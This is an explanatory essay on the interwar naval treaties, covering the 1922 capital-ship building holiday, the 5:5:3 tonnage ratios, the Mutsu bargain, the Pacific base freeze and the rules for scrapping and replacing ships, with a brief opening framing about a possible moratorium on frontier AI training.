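# Capital-ship building holidays and qualitative limits in the interwar naval treaties, and what they suggest about a moratorium on frontier AI training

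## The naval race after 1916 and the treaties that answered it

In the interwar naval treaties, signed between 1922 and 1936, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets. The first, the Washington treaty of February 1922, bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. These five agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years, a pause the American delegation called a naval holiday. They also fixed how much battleship tonnage each could own and capped the size and guns of any ship built later. The system lasted, with amendments, until the later 1930s, when Japan left it and war followed.

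Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence propose a training moratorium, an agreed halt to training runs (the computations that produce an AI model's parameters from data) above a stated size. The naval powers tried something similar by treaty. They stopped building capital ships, the strongest weapon they had, and kept most of their modern ones in service.

### What a capital ship was

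Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, which carried the heaviest guns afloat. Battlecruisers had thinner armour than battleships so that they could be faster. The Washington treaty defined a capital ship as any warship built from then on, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

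A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. Because that weight changes with the load, the treaty used *standard displacement*, the weight of the ship complete, manned, and stocked with ammunition and provisions, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. It was measured in long tons of 2,240 pounds. Ships already finished kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so figures for the fleets of 1921 are only roughly comparable.

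Calibre, the diameter of a gun's bore, is a proxy for the gun's power because the weight of a shell of a given shape grows with the cube of its diameter. A 16-inch shell therefore weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 12-inch one.

A treaty can use such measures to set quantitative or qualitative limits. A quantitative limit restricts how many ships, or how much total tonnage, a power may have. For example, the Washington treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of replacement capital ships. A qualitative limit restricts the characteristics of each ship, and the same treaty capped capital ships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

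Governments compared navies by their capital ships because they expected those ships to decide a war at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens believed that a battle fleet would deter a war or win it, provided that the fleet kept growing and modernising. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the American President, Warren Harding, and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, put the practical case at the opening of the Washington conference. Hughes's naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of relative strength, since the tonnage of smaller vessels could be set in proportion to it. The measure was also convenient, because even the largest navy had only a few dozen capital ships, each with a name, a recorded tonnage and a date of completion.

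Construction formally began when the yard laid the ship's keel, a step called laying down. Workers then built up the hull, launched it, and fitted it out afloat. The treaty's replacement tables allow three years from keel to completion, which was optimistic by the standards of American yards a few years earlier. Daniels (1917) reported the bids for four battlecruisers in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congressman Lemuel P. Padgett*. Two yards offered to build within 48 months, a third offered 51, and a fourth gave no time.

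No yard would quote a fixed price either. The Fore River company estimated direct labour and materials at $14.6 million a ship, nearly half of it for machinery, and asked for another 35 per cent to cover overheads and profit. The total of $19.7 million covered only the hull and machinery, not guns or armour. Congress had set a limit of $16.5 million, plus a fifth more for fast construction, but Daniels did not think four years was fast enough to qualify.

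### Three building programmes

The American programme, which came first, passed Congress on 29 August 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War. *United States Navy*, a press cable from that July, reported that the Senate's version of the bill provided for ten battleships, six battlecruisers, ten scout cruisers, fifty destroyers, and enough submarines and other craft to bring the total to 157 vessels. Builders were to start 66 of them immediately. The Senate had compressed a five-year plan into three years. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", a phrase that John Maurer cites in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

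The yards could not keep that timetable. Daniels told Congress in January 1917 that private builders were unable or unwilling to take on the whole programme with any assurance of speed, and that the navy's own yards were full. He asked for $12 million to enlarge them. Then the United States entered the war, and emergency shipbuilding delayed the programme further. Part of it had still not begun by the legal deadline for starting, which Congress removed in July 1919 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938).

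By November 1921, three years after the First World War ended, the United States had completed one of the sixteen capital ships that Congress had ordered during the war. Two more were afloat and thirteen were on the slipways, and a few of these were more than 80 per cent finished. The government had already spent over $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships, an average of $22 million each.

Japanese naval planners saw the American programme as a threat to their position in East Asia. To match it, they asked for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, the "eight-eight" fleet, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, won the government's approval. The American proposal of November 1921 lists these ships by name and shows how few were finished. The battleship *Nagato* was in service, and the Americans counted her sister *Mutsu* as launched but unfinished. Yards were building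 the battleships *Kaga* and *Tosa* and the battlecruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi*, and had gathered material for two more battlecruisers, *Atago* and *Takao*. Work on the other eight had not begun. The seven ships from *Mutsu* to *Takao* would have displaced about 289,000 tons in total, an average of about 41,000 tons each.

Britain joined the race last. It had come out of the war with the largest navy in the world but only one capital ship of the newest generation, the 41,200-ton battlecruiser *Hood*. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, said he would resign rather than give up supremacy at sea to the United States. In 1921 the Admiralty ordered four battlecruisers of 43,000 tons each, called "new Hoods" in the American proposal.

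Battleships had only recently grown this large. The treaty's list of American battleships ends with the *Delaware*, completed in 1910 at 20,000 tons. The *New York* is listed at 27,000 tons, the *Pennsylvania* at 31,400, and the *Maryland*, completed in 1921, at 32,600. The ships on order in Britain and Japan were 9,000 or 10,000 tons larger than the *Maryland*. Displacement had doubled in little more than a decade, and cost had risen with it.

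This growth made a lead in existing ships less valuable. The treaty's tables divide capital ships into those from before and those from after Jutland, the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets. Of the fifty ships that the United States, Britain and Japan would keep at the outset, only four belonged to the later group: the *Maryland*, the *Hood*, the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu*. Britain's 21 older ships would have counted for much less once fifteen new American ships entered service, so each government had a reason to respond to a rival's programme long before the rival had finished it. Hughes argued to the delegates that one programme led to another, and that they had to end the competition because no rule about how to compete would prevent this.

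### Why the governments wanted to stop

*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history written for the US Navy, ranks financial concerns above every other motive for the treaty. France and Italy had war damage to repair and could not afford a race. The three powers that were racing had each fallen into an economic slump.

In the United States the pressure came through Congress. Wilson had argued that the country must either join the League of Nations or arm itself for a harsher world, and the Senate had rejected the League. Harding, who succeeded him in 1921, at first supported the full building programme. Senator William Borah of Idaho had fought hard against the League but did not accept that staying out meant building battleships. He introduced a resolution calling on the President to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval construction. Congress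 adopted it overwhelmingly, and Harding sent the invitations. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that other Americans simply wanted the money spent at home.

Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and the country owed the United States a large war debt. The Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, feared that Washington would demand hard terms for repayment if the two countries began a naval race. He also thought that such a race might end in war, as the one with Germany had. In December 1920 he told colleagues that a decision to compete would be the biggest since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one made that year. Even the conservative press, which usually supported naval spending, opposed an increase. Lord Rothermere's *Sunday Pictorial* campaigned against "the folly of the big battleship".

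Japan felt the cost most sharply. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when the navy took almost a third of all national spending. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that March that armaments took half the national revenue, a figure that presumably includes the army. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent that year. Katō, who had pushed the eight-eight programme through himself, now said "I am at my wit's end" and complained that the nation's wealth had not kept pace with its naval spending.

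Katō also saw a strategic gain in an agreement. It would limit the American fleet as well as Japan's, and the Americans could otherwise build far more ships. According to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Nakatani 2021, International Encyclopedia of the First World War), he silenced the protests of the naval officers in his own delegation at Washington. He told them that Japan needed the treaty for its finances and its relations with the United States.

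It is unclear how real the American threat to keep building was. Harding told a friendly journalist a month before the conference that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's foreign relations committee, expected Britain and Japan to reject the American offer, in which case they would take the blame and Harding could go back to Congress for his ships. Maurer, in The National Interest, concludes that having the world's strongest economy gave the United States the upper hand. But Congress, which would have had to pay for the race, had just voted for a conference, and Hughes himself doubted that it would fund major bases in the western Pacific. If the threat was a bluff, it probably worked because Britain and Japan could see the fifteen hulls and could not count on Congress to abandon ships that were already well advanced.

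Some of the people who wanted to stop the race also doubted the value of battleships. Lord Northcliffe, Rothermere's brother and another newspaper owner, called them "probably useless". Lloyd George believed that their age was over and distrusted the naval experts who disagreed. A government gives up a weapon more easily when its leader expects it to be obsolete soon, so British consent was a little less of a sacrifice than it looks. The admirals had no such doubts. Beatty and the planners in Tokyo both wanted to counter the American programme with the newest capital ships.

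The desire to limit armaments had not been enough before. The Emperor of Russia called a conference at The Hague in 1899 with arms limitation on its programme, and a second followed in 1907. Both ended with resolutions that limits were desirable and that governments should study them. Germany had declared itself absolutely opposed to discussing disarmament at the second. By 1921, German crews had scuttled most of their fleet at Scapa Flow, and Russia was in a civil war. Hughes told the delegates that the power to act now rested with a small group of nations, all of them represented in the room. He then surprised them with a detailed offer to halt construction and scrap named ships, and they signed a treaty less than three months later.

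### The treaties in order

The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936. Its members tried several times to extend it, and the Office of the Historian's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament* documents the first attempt.

| Date | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | Washington treaty | Five powers halt most capital-ship building, fix total tonnage and cap the size and guns of each ship. |
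| 20 June to 4 August 1927 | Geneva conference | The United States, Britain and Japan fail to agree on limits for smaller warships. |
| 22 April 1930 | First London treaty | The holiday continues to the end of 1936, and the three largest navies accept limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. |
| 18 June 1935 | Anglo-German agreement | Britain accepts a German fleet larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. |
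| 25 March 1936 | Second London treaty | The United States, Britain and France keep qualitative limits but drop limits on total tonnage; Japan stays out. |
| From September 1939 | War in Europe | The powers at war suspend the limits that remain. |

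## Tonnage ratios and the scrapping of existing ships

On 12 November 1921, Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships at once, cancel the ones they had only planned, and scrap many of their older battleships. The remaining ships would set each navy's share. Hughes put off the question of France and Italy because the war had left their fleets in an abnormal state.

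The US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised on policy, had instead proposed that the three powers keep building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet 600,000, according to an account from Kansas State University. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, objected that limits based on the navy's needs would enlarge the American fleet. He and Admiral William Pratt suggested basing the limits on existing strength, and Hughes adopted the idea.

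Governments could agree more easily on their navies' existing strength than on what they needed. A navy's needs depend on which wars it expects to fight and where, so any government can argue for a larger figure. Hughes made this point in a U.S. State Department telegram of November 1921, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He thought the powers could only keep competing or stop where they were, and that a ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would restart the competition.

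### What Hughes asked each navy to give up

The proposal in Harding and Hughes names the ships and gives their tonnage. For unfinished ships, it gives the tonnage they would have displaced when complete.

| Power | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Total given up | Fleet left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 845,740 tons | 18 ships, 500,650 tons |
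| Britain | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 583,375 tons | 22 ships, 604,450 tons |
| Japan | 7 ships, 289,100 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons | 448,928 tons | 10 ships, 299,700 tons |

Japan would also cancel the eight planned ships on which no work had begun. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped. That count seems to leave out Britain's four new battlecruisers, which the yards had not yet laid down.

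The ships to be scrapped totalled about 1.88 million tons, well over half of it in ships that the Americans classed as unfinished. Counting ships both built and under construction, the United States would give up 63 per cent of its tonnage, Japan 60 per cent and Britain 49 per cent. In practice Britain would give up even less, because it had already scrapped some of the nineteen older ships on its list.

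Britain would at first keep about 100,000 tons more than the United States. Somogyi and Blanton explain this as compensation for Britain having stopped building earlier, which meant its ships were due to fall behind. The gap would close as new ships replaced old ones. Hughes proposed final ceilings of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Hughes told his ambassador that the Americans had not selected a ratio for Japan but had taken the fleets as they stood. The result depended on how they counted unfinished ships, which the American experts credited to each navy in proportion to the work done. On that basis, Hughes wrote, Japan's strength was closer to half of America's than to 60 per cent, so his offer was generous.

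Counting only finished ships gives a different result. The older ships and the fleets that Hughes would have left in place total 728,390 tons for the United States and 459,528 for Japan, or 63 per cent of the American tonnage. If the battleship *Mutsu* counts as finished, Japan's figure rises to about 68 per cent. These figures are rough, and the oldest ships were worth little in battle. Even so, the American case for 60 per cent relied heavily on counting unfinished ships.

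### Japan's case for 70 per cent

Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), traces the figure to their assumption that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defending fleet. On that assumption, Japan would be safe with two-thirds of the attacker's strength, and the navy asked for slightly more.

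If Japan's fleet were 70 per cent the size of America's, the American lead would be 1.43 to 1, just short of the 1.5 to 1 needed to win. At 60 per cent, the lead would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough. Officers therefore believed that these ten percentage points would decide who won a war.

The Japanese also had reason to think the Americans agreed with them. In October 1920 Japan obtained a confidential plan by three American officers for an offensive across the Pacific. From this and other reports, the Japanese Naval General Staff, which prepared war plans, gathered that the US Navy wanted a superiority of at least three to two before it would advance. Asada points out that both navies had learned their strategy from the writings of the American officer Alfred Thayer Mahan. Because the two navies shared a theory of what it took to win, they were bound to disagree about the ratio.

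Under the ceilings that the powers finally adopted, 70 per cent would have given Japan 367,500 tons, and 60 per cent gave it 315,000. The difference was one and a half battleships of the largest size that the treaty allowed. One more ship of that size would have brought Japan to exactly two-thirds of the American tonnage. This difference probably would not have decided a Pacific war, since gunnery, speed, fuel and the number of ships in dock would also have affected the outcome. But Asada describes the 70 per cent figure as an obsession within the Japanese navy, reinforced by years of war games.

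### How the delegates reached a bargain

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō accepted Hughes's plan in principle within days. The Spectator reported him as saying that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. He then publicly asked for a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent", with near equality in purely defensive vessels. Hughes told the embassy in Tokyo to do its utmost to prevent any change.

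Hughes had an advantage because American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegates' telegrams from Tokyo without their knowledge. Yardley revealed this in *The American Black Chamber* (1931), which includes a message of 28 November 1921. In it, the Japanese government told its delegates to fall back to 65 per cent if necessary and, as a last resort, to accept 60 per cent in return for a freeze on bases in the Pacific.

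It is less clear how much the codebreaking helped. In the U.S. State Department's *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from early December, the American ambassador reported that the Japanese foreign minister, Uchida Kōsai, was keeping to a policy of yielding on the ratio as part of a general agreement that included fortifications. Hughes could therefore have learned through ordinary diplomacy what Japan wanted in return. Katō's public request for slightly more than 60 per cent was an earlier sign of the same flexibility. The intercepted messages probably helped Hughes most by letting him hold out in late November with little fear that Japan would walk away.

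Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and the 5:5:3 ratio would have been a poor bargain for the United States if the alliance had continued. Their combined ceilings would have been 840,000 tons against 525,000 for the United States, and the General Board had insisted that the American navy equal their two navies combined while the alliance lasted. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan gave up the alliance to remove American suspicions, and a four-power pact replaced it.

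#### The freeze on Pacific bases

Katō thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than the exact fleet ratio. A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair shops near where it fights, and a damaged ship that has to recross the Pacific is out of the campaign for months. If the Americans could not build such bases near Japan, part of their numerical lead would be of no use there.

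Article XIX of the treaty gave him the freeze. It applied to the three Pacific powers and named the places:

- **United States:** its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii and those near the coasts of the mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. The Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians therefore fell under the freeze.
- **British Empire:** Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of 110° east, apart from those near Canada, and apart from Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lay west of the line, so Britain could build a base there.
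- **Japan:** the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores, but not the main Japanese islands.

In these places the powers could not establish new fortifications or naval bases, expand facilities for repairing and maintaining ships, or strengthen coastal defences. They could still replace worn-out weapons and equipment.

The United States would probably have built few of the ships that the freeze ruled out. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes that American naval strategists adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. Asada thinks the settlement as a whole made it infeasible for either the American or the Japanese navy to mount an offensive across the Pacific. If he is right, the base clause gave Japan much of the protection it had sought from the 70 per cent ratio.

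#### The exchange over the *Mutsu*

Hughes had listed the *Mutsu* for scrapping because it was launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the ship was already in commission, the Australian Press Association reported in *The Naval Ratio*, held in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. On that view, the *Mutsu* deserved the same treatment as the one finished ship of the American programme. Somogyi and Blanton add that donations from schoolchildren had largely paid for it. That is probably an exaggeration, given what a battleship cost, but it helps explain why the government could not easily scrap the ship.

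Katō, Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour settled the matter on 13 December. Japan had by then accepted the 60 per cent ratio without conditions, and Katō pleaded earnestly to keep the *Mutsu*. Balfour agreed, provided that the ratio did not change and Japan scrapped older tonnage. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the *Settsu*, an older battleship, which left it with ten ships and 13,600 more tons than Hughes had proposed.

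The other two powers then wanted compensation. The United States kept the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, two unfinished ships of the same class as the *Maryland*, and agreed to scrap two old ships once the new ones were complete. Britain had no comparable ship under construction. It received permission to build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and would scrap four older ones in return.

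The dispute over one Japanese battleship thus added four new ships to the British and American fleets. Although the public saw Katō save the *Mutsu*, the exchange left Japan behind the other two navies in modern ships. Hughes's first plan would have left each navy with one post-Jutland ship. After the exchange, Japan had two, while Britain and the United States were to have three each.

### What Articles II to IV fixed

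Foreign Relations of the United States published the final text as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922). Article II let each power keep the capital ships listed by name. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of every other capital ship, "built or building", apart from the American and British ships allowed under the *Mutsu* exchange. France and Italy initially did not have to scrap anything.

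In Article III, all five powers gave up their building programmes. They promised not to construct or acquire any new capital ship except as replacement tonnage, meaning ships built to replace those that had reached a set age or been lost. Article IV capped each power's total replacement tonnage. These caps are the source of the familiar ratio, and they were 5 per cent higher than Hughes had first proposed.

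| Power | Retained at the start | After the *Mutsu* exchange | Ceiling in Article IV | Ships of 35,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 500,650 tons | 18 ships, 525,850 tons | 525,000 tons | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 ships, 580,450 tons | 20 ships, 558,950 tons | 525,000 tons | 15 |
| Japan | 10 ships, 301,320 tons | no change | 315,000 tons | 9 |
| France | 10 ships, 221,170 metric tons | no change | 175,000 tons | 5 |
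| Italy | 10 ships, 182,800 metric tons | no change | 175,000 tons | 5 |

The last column is each ceiling divided by the 35,000-ton limit on a new ship. Every ceiling is an exact multiple of that limit, so the negotiators were in effect sharing out 49 battleships of the maximum size. A power could instead build more, smaller ships within its total.

The ceilings applied to the new ships that would gradually replace the old ones, and the fleets retained in 1922 had different proportions. At the start Japan had 60 per cent of America's tonnage but only 52 per cent of Britain's. Once the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* were complete and Britain had made its own changes, Japan would have 57 per cent of America's tonnage and 54 per cent of Britain's. It would reach 60 per cent of both only at the end of the replacement schedule. Japan's replacement table, in ibiblio's copy of the treaty, ends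 in 1942 with nine ships.

Britain and the United States were also to reach equality only later. The British Empire began with 16 per cent more tonnage than the United States, and its lead would shrink to 6 per cent when the two new British ships entered service. Since many British ships were older, Britain's lead in fighting strength was probably smaller than its lead in tonnage.

### Why the same ratio looked safe in Washington and unsafe in Tokyo

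The American government could regard 60 per cent as fair because it roughly reflected the number of modern ships Japan already had and was far more than Japan could have kept in an open race. Somogyi and Blanton put Japan's economy at 18 per cent of the size of America's, so the treaty allowed Japan more than three times the battleship tonnage that would have been proportional to its economy.

Two admirals in the Japanese delegation disagreed about what this economic gap meant. Katō Tomosaburō argued that no fleet would be large enough unless a country had the industry to support it in a long war. Japan lacked that industry, so he thought its security depended on avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy. He decided to accept the offer as soon as he heard it.

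Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert (no relation to Katō Tomosaburō), started from the same American industrial advantage. He argued that the United States needed a smaller fleet in peacetime because it could turn its factories to warships once fighting began. Japan, he thought, had to have its fleet ready beforehand and win an early battle, since a long war would exhaust it. He also believed that a sovereign state was entitled to full equality, so he considered 70 per cent a large concession already.

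His military reasoning was coherent, but it assumed that Japan could have had a larger fleet. Without a treaty the Americans could have kept building too, and Japan might have ended up with much less than 60 per cent. His point that the protections were temporary was stronger. Article XIX would expire with the rest of the treaty, and the United States could then begin building bases while Japan was still short of battleships. A Japanese planner who expected a war within twenty years had some reason to prefer ships to those protections.

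Katō Kanji went behind the back of his chief, Katō Tomosaburō, and ordered a telegraph officer to send his objections to the Naval General Staff. But Katō Tomosaburō, through his vice-minister in Tokyo, had already secured the consent of the government and of Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the hero of the war with Russia, and the dissent changed nothing at the conference. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, others saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

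Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922, but he was already ill. In February 1923 the Japanese government approved a new defence policy that named the United States as the most important hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy and predicted that a clash would come sooner or later. Asada sees Katō Kanji's influence in the document, which contradicted his chief's reasons for accepting the treaty. Katō Tomosaburō died that August, and officers who resented the ratio gained ground in the navy for the rest of the decade. In the 1930s Japan rejected the ratio.

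### How a navy had to scrap a ship

The treaty required a power to make a battleship due for scrapping permanently useless for combat, so laying it up in harbour was not enough. The rules divided this work into two stages, with deadlines that ran from 17 August 1923, when the governments exchanged ratifications and the treaty came into force (date printed on the UK Foreign Office's official copy).

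Within six months, by February 1924, the owner had to make the ship incapable of further warlike service. This meant removing or destroying:

1. all guns and their essential parts, the fire-control tops, and the revolving parts of the turrets and barbettes (the armoured mountings beneath the turrets);
2. the machinery that worked the hydraulic or electric gun mountings;
3. fire-control instruments and range-finders;
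4. ammunition, explosives and mines;
5. torpedoes, warheads and torpedo tubes;
6. wireless equipment;
7. the conning tower (the armoured control position) and all side armour, or else all the main propelling machinery;
8. platforms for aircraft and other aviation equipment.

The seventh item let the owner either remove a ship's armour and keep its engines, or keep the armour and leave the ship unable to move under its own power. Either way, restoring the ship would have taken a great deal of time and dockyard work, and other governments would have had a good chance of noticing.

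The second stage had to be complete within eighteen months, by February 1925. The owner could sink the ship permanently, break it up, or convert it into a target. Breaking it up meant removing or destroying the machinery, boilers and armour, and all the deck, side and bottom plating. Each power could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. France and Italy could also each retain two of their old ships for training from 1931, after destroying the conning towers.

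Older ships that a power kept until they were replaced followed a similar timetable. Disabling an old ship had to start by the day its successor was complete. If construction was delayed, disabling had to start within four years of the laying of the new keel, so a power could not keep both ships by putting off the last few weeks of work on the new one.

Article XIII of the treaty also forbade the powers to turn a scrapped ship back into a warship, except for a few hulls that they could convert into aircraft carriers. Article XVIII barred them from giving or selling any warship to a foreign navy, so an unwanted battleship could not stay in service under another flag.

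The American battleship *Washington* was one of the ships destroyed under the rules. It belonged to the same class as the *Maryland*, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and was designed to carry eight 16-inch guns. A yard in Camden, New Jersey, laid the keel on 30 June 1919 and launched the hull on 1 September 1921. The *Mutsu* exchange saved two of its sister ships, but the *Washington* stayed on the scrapping list.

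Work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the delegates signed the treaty and eighteen months before it came into force. The ship was 75.9 per cent complete. The navy was not yet legally required to stop, but further construction would have added to the cost of a ship it had agreed to destroy.

In November 1924, three months before the final deadline, the navy towed the hull out to sea and used it to test weapons. On the first day, the navy attacked it with two torpedoes carrying 400 pounds of explosive each and exploded three one-tonne bombs close by. The hull listed only three degrees. The testers then set off another 400 pounds of TNT on board, and the hull still floated.

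Two days later the navy dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on the ship from 4,000 feet, and only one went through. The battleships *New York* and *Texas* then sank it with fourteen more 14-inch shells. The navy concluded from these trials that the deck armour of its existing battleships was inadequate and that future ones should have triple bottoms.

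## The building holiday and the replacement schedule

The treaty cut the fleets of 1921 to an agreed size by scrapping ships. To stop the powers from building their fleets back up, it barred new capital ships for ten years and set a timetable for construction afterwards.

Hughes's opening speech, in Harding and Hughes, called for a holiday of "not less than 10 years". According to a press cable held by the National Library of New Zealand, he proposed that no power replace a capital ship until ten years after the agreement was signed, and that after that only ships twenty years old could be replaced. The final text counted the ten years from 12 November 1921, the day of the speech, which ended the holiday about three months earlier than counting from the signing would have. Because the treaty came into force only in August 1923, the governments kept to the holiday for its first year and a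 half without any legal duty.

### What the clauses forbade

Article III forbade the powers to build or acquire any capital ships except replacement tonnage. Without the ban on acquisition, a government could have bought a battleship from a foreign yard or taken one over, as Britain did in 1914 when it seized two battleships that its yards had built for Turkey. Both ships, the *Agincourt* and the *Erin*, were on the British scrapping list in 1922. In the UK Foreign Office text, Article XVII also barred a power at war from using a warship that its yards were building for another country.

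Chapter II, Part 3 of the treaty then defined replacement:

- A power could replace a capital ship twenty years after the ship's completion.
- It could lay the keel of the successor no earlier than seventeen years after that completion.
- It could lay no capital-ship keel at all until ten years from 12 November 1921. The exceptions were two new British ships and any replacement tonnage "specifically mentioned" in the treaty's tables.
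- The new ships had to fit within the power's total tonnage under Article IV.

The wording about the tables was evidently meant for France and Italy, whose tables scheduled new keels for 1927 and 1929. But the American, British and Japanese tables scheduled keels for 1931 without naming a month. Read literally, the exception would have let these three countries start building in January 1931, ten months before the holiday ended. The issue never came up, because by January 1931 they had agreed to a longer holiday.

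The British battleship *Iron Duke* shows how the rules worked together. It was completed in 1914, so it would turn twenty in 1934. Its successor could be laid down seventeen years after its completion, in 1931, the year the ten-year bar ended. The ibiblio copy of the British table lists two new ships as laid down in 1931 and entering service in 1934, when the *Iron Duke* and its three sister ships would leave the fleet.

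In this example the age rule and the ten-year bar give the same date. For most of the ships kept by the three largest navies, the age rule alone prevented laying down a successor before 1932, so the ten-year bar made no difference. The dates the age rule alone would have allowed can be calculated from each ship's age at scrapping, which the tables list. The United States could have laid down successors to the *Florida* and the *Utah* in 1928, and to the *Wyoming* and the *Arkansas* in 1929. Japan could have laid down a successor to one ship, the *Kongō*, in 1930. Britain, after its two new ships, had no ship old enough for a successor to be laid down before 1931.

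The ten-year bar by itself therefore held back only five ships. The rest of the holiday followed from the rule that a new ship had to replace an old one. The powers had just agreed to scrap their oldest ships, and the ones they kept were too young to replace.

### How American construction was to resume

The replacement tables were more detailed than the general rules. For each of the three largest navies, they listed the years in which it could lay down new ships and the old ships it would give up in exchange. The schedule below is from the ibiblio copy of the American table, with a last column added to show how many ships would have been under construction at the end of each year.

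| Year | Keels laid | New ships completed | Old ships scrapped | Ships in fleet | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2 | 0 | none | 18 | 2 |
| 1932 | 2 | 0 | none | 18 | 4 |
| 1933 | 1 | 0 | none | 18 | 5 |
| 1934 | 2 | 2 | *Florida*, *Utah*, *Wyoming* | 17 | 5 |
| 1935 | 1 | 2 | *Arkansas*, *Texas*, *New York* | 16 | 4 |
| 1936 | 2 | 1 | *Nevada*, *Oklahoma* | 15 | 5 |
| 1937 | 1 | 2 | *Arizona*, *Pennsylvania* | 15 | 4 |
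| 1938 | 2 | 1 | *Mississippi* | 15 | 5 |
| 1939 | 2 | 2 | *New Mexico*, *Idaho* | 15 | 5 |
| 1940 | 0 | 1 | *Tennessee* | 15 | 4 |
| 1941 | 0 | 2 | *California*, *Maryland* | 15 | 2 |
| 1942 | 0 | 2 | *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | 15 | 0 |

Under the replacement schedule, American yards would have laid two keels in 1931, two in 1932 and one in 1933, while the fleet stayed at eighteen ships. In 1934 the first two new battleships would have replaced three old ones. The new ships came to 70,000 tons and the old ones to 69,650, so the fleet's total tonnage would barely have changed. Similar exchanges in 1935 and 1936 would have reduced the fleet to fifteen ships.

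From then on, new ships would have replaced old ones and the total would have stayed the same. The yards would have kept laying one or two keels a year until 1939, and from 1933 to 1940 they would always have had four or five battleships under construction. In November 1921 they had been working on fifteen at once. By the end of 1942, every ship that the United States had kept under the treaty would have been replaced, including the *Maryland*, which was new when the delegates signed.

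Britain was to lay down the same number of ships in the same years as the United States. Japan's table, also at ibiblio, lists one keel a year from 1931 to 1939. The totals were fifteen ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan, so the 5:5:3 ratio applied to the rate of building as well as to the finished fleets. A navy could scrap its old ships in a different order, as long as it scrapped the number shown for each year.

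Together the three navies would have built 39 battleships, or 1,365,000 tons, in twelve years. That is nearly three-quarters of the tonnage Hughes had asked them to give up in 1921. The negotiators were planning to rebuild all three battle fleets completely, slowly enough and on similar enough schedules that no government could get far ahead of another.

### Who could build during the holiday

#### The two British ships

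Britain gained the right to build two battleships in the bargain over the *Mutsu*. Article II permitted the ships, and the British replacement table scheduled both to be laid down in 1922 and completed in 1925. In return, Britain had to scrap four ships that would by then have been only twelve or thirteen years old. The general age rule would not have allowed Britain to replace them until the 1930s.

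According to Papers Past, the three governments considered Britain's surplus tonnage fair because of the age of its *Royal Sovereign* and *Queen Elizabeth* classes. Some American officers disagreed, including one cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, who estimated the British lead in tonnage at practically one capital ship and expected it to last until the replacement programme was complete.

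Britain laid down the two ships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, in December 1922 and completed them in 1927, taking almost five years instead of the three in the table. If the ships in the 1931 schedule had been built at that pace, most would have been finished late. Because of the treaty's four-year limit on such delays, Britain had to start disabling the four old ships by December 1926, months before either new ship was ready.

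#### France and Italy

France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons of capital ships in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929, when the other signatories could lay down none. They could also replace some ships early. In the French replacement table (ibiblio), the ship begun in 1927 replaces the *Jean Bart* and the *Courbet* in 1930, when both would be seventeen years old.

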